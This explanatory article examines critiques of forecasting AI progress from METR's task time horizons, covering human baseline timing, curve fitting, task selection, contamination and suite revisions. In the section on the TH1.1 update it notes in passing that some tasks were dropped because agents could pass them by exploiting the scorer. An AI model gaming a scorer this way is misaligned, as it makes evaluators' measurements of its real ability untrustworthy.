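# Criticisms of forecasting AI progress from METR's task time horizons

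## How METR measures time horizons and how forecasters extend the trend

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the working time a skilled person needs for the same tasks. In METR's data, the time horizon of the best available systems has grown exponentially since 2019, at first doubling about every seven months and lately faster.

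Forecasters extend that line to predict when AI will complete projects that take a person a month, or when it will do most of the work of AI research. Many arguments about AI now rely on the chart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recounts that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and that it helped set off calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. Unlike a transistor count, a time horizon is a statistical estimate, and critics have objected to nearly every step in producing it.

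### Timing people, then testing agents

METR first times people on a set of tasks. It then gives the same tasks, several times each, to AI agents. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, look at the results and try again. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success on a task to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and draws a straight line through them.

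*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest 66 are the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. For example, people take about three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote these tasks so it could measure early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fail everything longer than a minute.

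Another 97 tasks come from HCAST and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take from one minute to about 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data between formats, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a financial backtesting tool thirtyfold by writing custom code for graphics processors. The last seven tasks are open-ended machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which count as eight hours each. Every task in the three sets has written instructions and an automatic scorer, and needs little knowledge of any particular company or codebase.

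METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks. For the 2025 paper, they were professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and the paper uses more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. This is an average on the logarithmic scale, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours. The exceptions are the RE-Bench tasks, which are all assigned eight hours because baseliners had a fixed period in which to do as well as they could, and 21 HCAST tasks, for which METR's researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

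Kwa and colleagues then tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, with about eight runs per model and task. Each run counts as either a success or a failure. Where a task yields a graded score, METR sets the threshold for success at human level, and a run that gets most of the way to it counts as a failure. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

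### Reading a success curve

For each agent Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to these results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, and t is the human time of that task. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each agent so that the curve matches its record of successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of times matter, so going from 10 minutes to 20 has the same effect inside the bracket as going from 10 hours to 20.

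Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. With logarithms to base 2, those two points put β at roughly 0.7. A two-hour task is about one doubling above the 50% horizon, so the difference in logarithms is about −1. Multiplying by β gives −0.7, which the logistic function converts to a 33% chance of success. The chance is 67% for a half-hour task, which is about one doubling below the horizon, about 20% for a four-hour task, and about 11% for an eight-hour task. An agent with a "one-hour horizon" therefore completes some tasks far longer than an hour and fails many much shorter ones.

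The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests. Test designers normally estimate a question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead uses the time humans take to complete a task as the measure of its difficulty, so it can express an agent's ability in minutes and hours rather than as an abstract score. The data gave this choice some support, since the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate across the 2025 tasks.

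The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon without assuming a particular formula. For tasks drawn from some population, the success curve gives an agent's expected success rate on tasks of human time t. The horizon at level q is the human time where that rate equals q, so it depends on both the agent and the population of tasks. The logistic formula is only one way to estimate the curve.

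### The trend line and the one-month forecast

The last step is an ordinary linear regression of the logarithm of h on the release date:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They obtained the interval by randomly resampling their task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting everything each time. The procedure uses release dates only to fit this trend. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, each agent's horizon is estimated without them, so the curve-fitting does not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

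To turn the line into a forecast, Kwa and colleagues chose a target of one month of full-time work, or 167 hours. They reasoned that a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month, and that an AI able to match people on month-long tasks could write large applications or make scientific discoveries. Extending the line to that target gave a central estimate of late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. This is the source of the paper's best-known prediction, that within five years AI will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

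That prediction was conditional on the results carrying over to real software work. The interval also covers only the noise in the data, while Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to differences between their tasks and real ones and to possible changes in the growth rate.

Other forecasters make the same calculation with different targets or dates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast from January 2026 that started from the longest time horizon then on record, about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. At the long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year, the longest horizon would be a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up.

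METR's latest results appeared on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Results were weaker where the work called for judgment. METR's staff thought none of the AI evaluations designed by the models were useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

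### Two common misreadings

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people, though many people take it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its estimates, reports that agents are several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer steps. An agent with a one-week horizon could take an afternoon or a month to finish a task that takes a person a week.

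Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 paper, writing for METR (2026), describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labor must be serial, METR counts solving a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. A long task, for METR, is one like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs would understand.

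A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks, though it is also misread as meaning that the AI can do any such task. The success rate also varies widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether such an agent can do a particular two-hour job therefore depends mostly on the kind of job, and trying again after a failure will often not help.

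The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by orders of magnitude. The human baseliners were new to the code or data each task involved, so METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

Even in software, a time horizon is a poor guide to which tasks people can safely delegate. Kwa writes in a note for METR that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures are too damaging or too hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that gets automated. An agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix.

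### Errors in level and errors in slope

A flaw in the method can damage a forecast in two ways. It can misstate the level, which is the size of the horizon at a given date, or it can misstate the slope, the rate at which the horizon grows. The two have very different consequences, and the arithmetic is short. If the horizon today is h and the doubling time is D, reaching a target H takes log₂(H/h) doublings, so the wait is

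D × log₂(H/h)

If the true horizon is half the measured one, the wait until AI reaches a target horizon grows by exactly one doubling time, whether the target is a week, a month or a decade of work. A tenfold overestimate adds 3.3 doubling times, a little under two years at the 2025 pace. If the measured horizon is right but the true doubling time is twice the measured one, the whole wait doubles, so the error is larger for more distant targets.

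Kwa and colleagues work through the case of OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years to that forecast, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years. The measured horizon would have to be too high by a factor of 256 to cause the same 4.8-year delay.

METR's researchers defend the slope of the trend but concede a good deal about its level. In a note for METR, Kwa gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, and admits to having no idea whether the true figure is nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. At seven months per doubling, using the low end of that interval would move any forecast date about ten months later, and using the high end would move it about fifteen months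 earlier. But much of the error is common to all the models. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easier for AI than other tasks that take humans the same time, every model's horizon would come out too long, and the trend line would shift upward without changing slope.

By the same reasoning, multiplying every human time by a constant would multiply every fitted horizon by that constant but leave the doubling time unchanged. A proposed flaw in the human times can therefore affect the doubling time only if the percentage error varies with task length. Such an error matters because later models get their horizons from longer tasks. For example, the recorded times might be right for one-minute tasks but twice as long as they should be for tasks of 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours), with the error growing steadily on the logarithmic scale in between. Ten true doublings would then appear as eleven,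 and the measured doubling time would be 9% too short. The distortion is mild because the tasks cover such a wide range.

A trend fitted only to recent models does not have this protection. If the same twofold error builds up over just the last three doublings, they are measured as four, and the estimated doubling time is a quarter too short. Kwa relays a similar concern from METR's Tom Cunningham that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a consistent error in estimating their length could misstate how much growth sped up in 2025.

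Reanalyses mostly support the distinction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical spread between baseliners would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time. A single mistake can also affect both the horizons and the doubling time. METR (2026) reported in March that it had fixed an error in regularization, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The fix cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so it lowered the recent end of the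 trend line and made the line slightly less steep.

The argument that errors in slope matter more than errors in level was strongest when the target was far away. A horizon of one work week (40 hours) is only about two doublings short of one month, or a little over seven months at the pace in Faisal's account. Overestimating the current level by a factor of two would now make the wait 50% longer. Overestimating it by a factor of four would double the wait, as would a doubling time twice as long as estimated. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was already more than four times the central estimate.

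## Errors in the human completion times

METR takes a task's human completion time from a few paid attempts or, for most of the longest tasks, from a researcher's estimate. Some of these times are probably wrong by a factor of two or more. Their effect on a forecast depends mainly on whether the errors grow with task length.

### Where the times come from

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, reports that most of the baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Outside contractors made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded, an average of fewer than four successes for each task that had any. METR employees did each of the SWAA tasks, which last only seconds, three or four times. They used a web app that started timing them after they had read the general instructions.

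METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times because times for the same task are roughly log-normal, so someone who takes three times as long as usual is about as common as someone who takes a third as long. An ordinary average would give the slow person far more weight. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that the ordinary average would make the human times about 25% longer.

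METR discards failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Many people failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong specialty, and METR could not afford enough attempts to work out how each task's success rate rises with time spent. But discarding failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people finish a task in four hours and three others give up after six. METR records four hours, although half the people needed more than six. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time. If so, METR may be underestimating how fast AI is improving.

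Kwa and colleagues fitted the same success curve to the baseliners as to the models. The baseliners' 50% horizon came out at about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this horizon artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online post, argues for using the human success rates anyway. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than the baseliners, and finds that this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. This estimate of much faster growth relies on the data most affected by people quitting. If baseliners gave up on long tasks they could have finished, a model can beat them on those tasks with a low success rate.

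When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR's researchers estimate its completion time from evidence such as informal trial runs and the times of similar tasks, and sometimes consult an expert. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. When METR expanded its suite to TH1.1 in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured times fell from six to five. The other 26 have only estimated times, which Cotra, who now works at METR, calls "guesstimated".

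### Witkin's case against the baselines

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in *Transformer*, Nathan Witkin argues that the human times are too compromised for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. Quoting METR's paper on HCAST, Witkin reports that METR recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its employees' professional networks, and that they made 563 attempts. In Witkin's view, around three people per task from one social circle cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans".

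This is a fair complaint about the word "humans" and about the time for any single task. But a horizon draws on well over a hundred tasks, so one person's unusually slow time has little effect on it. A bias shared by the whole pool of baseliners is a more serious problem, and its direction is unclear. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the human times too short. They also think the baseliners know far less about the work than an employee would, which would make the times too long.

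Witkin also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. According to Witkin, they received $50 to $100 an hour and could earn two bonuses. Each baseliner who succeeded at a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest to succeed also got their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argues that most baseliners still did better by working slowly, because they could not expect to be the fastest.

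Working slowly benefits contractors financially only if they have no other paid task to move on to. If a contractor is paid $100 an hour for a task that takes four hours on average, finishing in four hours without being fastest earns $400 in wages and a $200 bonus, or $150 an hour. Taking six hours earns $800, but only $133 an hour. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, say contractors had reason to guess quickly or give up, then move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. That would produce more failures rather than slower successes. But a person who did only four tasks in all may not have had many others to choose from. Nobody has timed the same tasks under a different pay scheme, so the size of the effect is unknown.

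The evidence better supports Witkin's criticism about context, meaning what an experienced employee already knows about a project. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port.

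Witkin's best evidence is an experiment by METR itself. Its staff took five recent issues from one of their own code repositories and asked outside baseliners to fix them. The repository's maintainers had been five to 18 times faster. Kwa and colleagues give both times for only four fixes:

| Fix | Maintainer | Baseliner | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
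| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

Three of the four issues took the maintainers five minutes. In the other, Issue 8, the baseliner's work still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it, so the real gap was larger. The ratios vary threefold, but the differences all lie between 64 and 93 minutes, as one would expect if a newcomer needs a little over an hour to learn their way around the code, whatever the repair. If that extra time stayed at 80 minutes, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a newcomer only 17% longer.

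Four fixes are too few to establish such a pattern, but another small test by METR also suggests it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR had baseliners try four problems estimated at under 15 minutes, which it had been counting as about four minutes each. The baseliners took 33 minutes on average, about eight times as long. Two problems estimated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours, close to the two hours METR had been counting.

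Kwa and colleagues accept much of Witkin's conclusions about the level of the horizon. On the repository issues, the models did about as well as the baseliners' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. One of the five-minute fixes was to write simple comments in ten files, and the models failed it in all of roughly 30 runs. These results support METR's advice to read a human time as a new hire's. If maintainers were also five to 18 times faster on long tasks, AI would match them 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later than the chart suggests, or 16 to 29 months at seven months per doubling.

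### When the errors cancel

Witkin often heard the reply that the human times might all be wrong in the same way, which would change the scale of the chart but not the speed of growth. A simple formula shows when that reply works. Suppose that METR records a time t for a task that truly takes T minutes, where

t = c · T^k

The factor c stretches every time by the same proportion. The exponent k makes the error depend on length: if k is above 1, METR overstates long tasks more than short ones. An agent whose true horizon is H then gets a measured horizon of h = c · H^k, so

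log₂ h = log₂ c + k · log₂ H

If the true horizon H doubles every D months, log₂ H rises by 1/D each month and log₂ h rises by k/D, so the measured doubling time is D/k. The factor c does not affect the doubling time. The error cannot be detected from the agents' results, because the logistic curve fits the distorted times exactly as well as the true ones, with a steepness of β/k instead of β.

If every recorded time is ten times too long, only c is wrong, and the correct forecast date is 3.3 doublings later. That is about a year at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

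If one-minute tasks have the right times but tasks recorded as eight hours truly take two, then c is 1 and 480 = 120^k, which gives k ≈ 1.29. A measured doubling time of seven months would then mean a true one of about nine. The true starting point would also be lower, since a model measured at 40 hours would have a true horizon of about seven hours. With a measured doubling time of 3.6 months, a forecaster would expect one-month tasks in a little over seven months, but the true wait would be about 21.

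Witkin thinks the errors are of this second kind. Very short tasks cannot get much shorter, but specialists might finish long ones much faster, so a better sample of people would reduce the long times and flatten the trend. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture, since METR did not hire those specialists, and the few measurements available suggest the opposite. In METR's tests on real code, unfamiliarity slowed people proportionally more on short tasks. Discarding failed attempts probably shortens the recorded times of long tasks the most. Both effects push k below 1, which would mean that AI is improving faster than the chart shows.

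Time spent reading instructions similarly affects trends that start in 2023. If half of the ten minutes recorded for one task is reading, and the eight hours recorded for a longer task is accurate, the two are really 6.6 doublings apart rather than 5.6. A measured doubling time of seven months over that range would really be about six. Reading time may also help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. The full trend since 2019 is less affected, because METR excluded instructions from its SWAA times and reading them is a small part of a task that lasts hours.

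### Random error at the long end

Even errors with no consistent direction can distort the horizons of the best models. In March 2026 METR published an analysis that treats the time of each attempt as the task's true length multiplied by log-normal noise. METR estimated from tasks with several successful attempts that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length. Averaging four attempts would narrow that to a factor of about 1.65. METR also looked at tasks whose length researchers had estimated before anyone completed them, and found that 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four.

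Noise of this size probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. A task with one of the highest recorded times is more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated. If a task recorded as 16 hours really takes eight, an agent that completes it gets credit for a 16-hour task. The error matters most for models with time horizons near the top of the suite's range.

In one of two corrections it tried, METR capped every human completion time at eight hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%, and some horizons stayed above eight hours, so the long horizons cannot be due to a few extreme overestimates of human times.

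The other correction was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Since nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, SIMEX adds more and observes what happens. For each of several amounts of extra noise, METR generated 200 altered sets of task times and recalculated the horizons. It then fitted the curve

h(λ) / h(0) = e^(bλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise, λ = 1 doubles the noise variance already in the data, and b is the growth rate of the horizon as noise increases. Setting λ to −1 extends the curve back to an imaginary dataset with no noise, where the horizon is h(0) · e^(−b).

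Using SIMEX, METR estimated that the 50% horizons of the best models should be about 30% lower, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which a 30% cut would reduce to a little over eight. The correction also makes the trend slightly less steep, because it lowers the horizons of earlier models by much less. GPT-4's horizon in TH1.1 was 3.5 minutes, about 7.7 doublings below 12 hours. Taking 30% off the 12 hours leaves 7.2 doublings and lengthens the doubling time by about 7%. A 60% cut would lengthen it by about 21%. SIMEX corrects only for random errors, so it would not fix a consistent tendency by researchers to overestimate how long the longer tasks take.

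Witkin also objects that METR's published confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times. They do, because METR's resampling keeps those times fixed. An independent reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, has the same gap and warns that its intervals are therefore too narrow. But METR tested the effect of noise separately. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread between baseliners, then recalculated when AI would reach a one-month time horizon, repeating this 10,000 times. Kwa reports that the noise had minimal impact.

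### The November 2026 reanalysis

Witkin was confident that intervals for the human times would be "enormous", and argued that nobody could calculate proper ones from such a sample. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 29, 2026 estimated the uncertainty in these times, allowing for the small number of attempts per task, the tasks that have only estimates, and the failed attempts that METR discards. Including it widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. The intervals for single tasks are wide, as Witkin expected. With four attempts and the spread that METR measured, a 95% interval runs from less than half the recorded time to more than double it. The effect on the horizons is smaller because most of this uncertainty averages out across the whole suite.

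Other changes moved the horizons much more. Counting failed attempts as evidence raised them by 28% to 47%, which would bring a forecast date forward by about two and a half to four months if horizons double every seven months. This shift is roughly as large as METR's SIMEX correction, but in the opposite direction. If METR's baseliners were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, moving a forecast about eight months earlier or later. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case.

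These results support the claim that the trend since 2019 holds despite most errors in the human times. They do not settle Witkin's argument about specialists, because a reanalysis of METR's baseliners cannot show how fast other people would have been. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, which could easily have happened because people had some choice over which tasks to attempt. If the people who did eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the shortest ones, a typical person would need 16 hours for those tasks. In that case k would be about 0.9, and a measured doubling time of seven months would really be 6.3 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

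## Which tasks are in the suite and how that affects the trend

Random errors in the human times mostly cancel, because each horizon is estimated from the whole suite. But TH1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has only 228 tasks, in about 80 families of similar tasks. They range from one second to 30 hours, so few are near any given length. In March 2026 METR named the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

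### How few tasks carry the estimate

The best models' horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five during 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post from December 2025, points out that TH1 had just 14 tasks in the range that mattered most that year, one to four hours, and only six of those took more than two hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole fitted curve down. Most of the six were capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The post's author suspects that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had been wary of training its models to hack. If so, that caution lowered a figure that people read as a measure of general software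 skill.

Running the agents more often does little to make the estimate more precise. Agents tend to pass a given task on every run or fail it on every run, so 14 tasks give little more than 14 independent observations. With 14 tasks drawn at random, the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 13 percentage points. The success curve falls by β/4 per doubling of task length near its middle, or about 17 points if β is 0.7. An error of 13 points therefore shifts the task length at which the curve crosses 50% by three quarters of a doubling, a factor of 1.7. METR's estimates are somewhat more precise than this because tasks of other lengths also help locate the curve.

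### Whether the trend is built in

The post's most ambitious claim is that the straight line on METR's chart follows almost automatically from the logistic formula. With β fixed at 0.7, the author recovered the exponential trend from only each model's overall accuracy and the task lengths, without using data on which tasks each model completed.

The mathematics of the fit explains why. When β is fixed, the best-fitting curve is the one that predicts as many successes in total as the model achieved, so accuracy alone determines the horizon. The relation is especially simple if the tasks are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. Between the shortest task, t_min, and the longest, t_max, there are N = log₂(t_max/t_min) doublings, and a model that completes a share S of the tasks has a horizon of roughly

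log₂ h = log₂ t_min + N × S

The range from one second to 30 hours spans about 17 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon requires about six more percentage points of accuracy, or ten more of the 170 tasks in TH1. The real results are close to this. One commenter on the post notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 70%, and that METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon to be about double GPT-5's.

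So a modest gain in accuracy does produce a large gain in horizon. But the formula doesn't include time, so horizons grow exponentially only if accuracy rises at a steady rate, which the formula doesn't guarantee. A METR employee replied that the trend comes from three facts about the data: the tasks are spread roughly evenly on the logarithmic scale, accuracy has risen roughly linearly, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks. The employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still got exponential growth. Another reader estimated the success rate around each task length without assuming a curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then moved toward the view that the logistic fit does not matter.

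The post also questions whether length predicts success once tasks take more than a minute. Without the very short SWAA tasks, length explains about 51% of the variation in success rates, down from 83%. Thomas Kwa replied that any such figure falls when the range of lengths shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, however much it mattered in general. A reader refitted the line without SWAA and found it about as steep, with average success dropping 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length instead of 7.2. Kwa's defense therefore holds for the trend, but length still leaves about half the variation among the longer tasks unexplained.

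Kwa largely agreed with the post about the number of tasks, and placed their limited number and distribution near the top of the reasons people overrate time horizons. The criticism is valid, but it barely affects the overall trend from seconds in 2019 to hours in 2025, because that trend uses tasks of every length. It matters more for a trend fitted to one year of models, or a comparison between two successive models, which may depend on a dozen tasks.

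### Tasks that resemble the training

The HCAST paper describes each task, and most of those between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are capture-the-flag contests or machine-learning engineering. The post's author also argues that a developer who wanted a longer horizon could buy similar problems from a data vendor and train on them. The author does not accuse anyone of doing this to improve a result on METR's chart. But developers have commercial reasons to train on the same skills, and OpenAI has openly targeted both in its Codex coding models. Either way, METR is testing models on skills that their developers have tried hard to improve.

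Automatic scoring makes the suite's tasks more like the ones AI models are trained on. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to a successful attempt, is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as it can for every task in TH1 and TH1.1. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

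METR aims new tasks just ahead of what it expects coming models to manage, and needs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions. A long task that meets these conditions probably suits AI better than an ordinary job of the same length. The advantage probably grows with length, since many one-minute jobs are self-contained but very few month-long ones are. Horizons would then grow faster on METR's tasks than on everyday software work. Some other benchmarks select against AI. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, kept only questions that the best models of the time got wrong, which made those models look weak.

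The effect of training on the slope is easier to see, because developers began using reinforcement learning heavily on automatically checkable software tasks only late in the period METR covers. Suppose, for illustration, that this training made Claude Opus 4.5's horizon twice as long as on software work that developers do not target, and did nothing for GPT-4. In TH1.1, Opus 4.5 is 6.5 doublings ahead of the first GPT-4, so removing one would make the doubling time between the two models 18% longer. Nobody has measured the actual size of the effect. Someone forecasting automatically checkable software work would not need to correct for it.

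### Public tasks and memorized answers

Models may also have seen some of the tasks in training. Witkin reports that 64 HCAST tasks, about 34% of the total, have public solutions, which have almost certainly ended up in training data. To estimate how many of these were in TH1, Witkin checked 35 of TH1's 46 HCAST task families against the contamination risks listed in the HCAST paper. Eleven families had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. Witkin concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in TH1 were at some risk of contamination, and that memorized answers would raise scores on some tasks and not others, which would distort the trend as well as the level.

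Witkin counted task families, which contain one to 20 tasks each, so the share of tasks could be quite different. A model also may not have memorized every public task. In March 2026, METR ran a more direct test by leaving out the public tasks to see whether horizons fell. It counted 34 public tasks in TH1.1: one from SWAA, 28 of the 157 from HCAST, and all five from RE-Bench. This is a much smaller share of HCAST than Witkin's. The two counts may define "public" differently, so some tasks with solutions online could remain in METR's private set.

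On the private tasks alone, the 50% horizons of most models changed by 5% to 10%, and some went up. A 10% change is about a seventh of a doubling, which moves a forecast by a month at most. The 80% horizons changed more and fell for many recent models.

Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, was the exception. Its 50% horizon dropped from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on three of them and in 86% of runs on the fourth, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half of its runs on each.

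The evidence is against memorization as the cause of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. In RE-Bench tasks, the agent must make a program or model perform as well as possible, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimization tasks in Anthropic's own tests. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

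Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, so a rise to 12 hours in two and a half months looked like 1.3 doublings. On private tasks, the rise was only about half a doubling, so four tasks account for more than half of the apparent jump.

### What happened when METR changed the tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its TH1 task suite with TH1.1, and comparing the two helps show how the choice of tasks affects the trend. METR removed 15 of the 170 old tasks, added 73 and revised the definitions, human completion times or both for 53. The new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks only after the 2025 paper. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an agent could pass by exploiting the scorer.

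METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. The changes followed a pattern:

| Model | Horizon in TH1 | Horizon in TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
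| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

From TH1 to TH1.1, time horizon estimates fell for the early models and rose for the later ones. GPT-5 was 4.7 doublings ahead of the first GPT-4 in TH1 and 5.9 doublings ahead in TH1.1, so the apparent progress between the same two models grew by about a quarter.

METR had also moved to new software for running the agents, but this explains little of the change in horizons. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software and got nearly the same horizons. It also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, and the model's horizon still fell by 35%.

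All the new estimates in the table lie inside the model's old 95% interval except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which is slightly below. This is only limited reassurance, because the intervals describe how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1.

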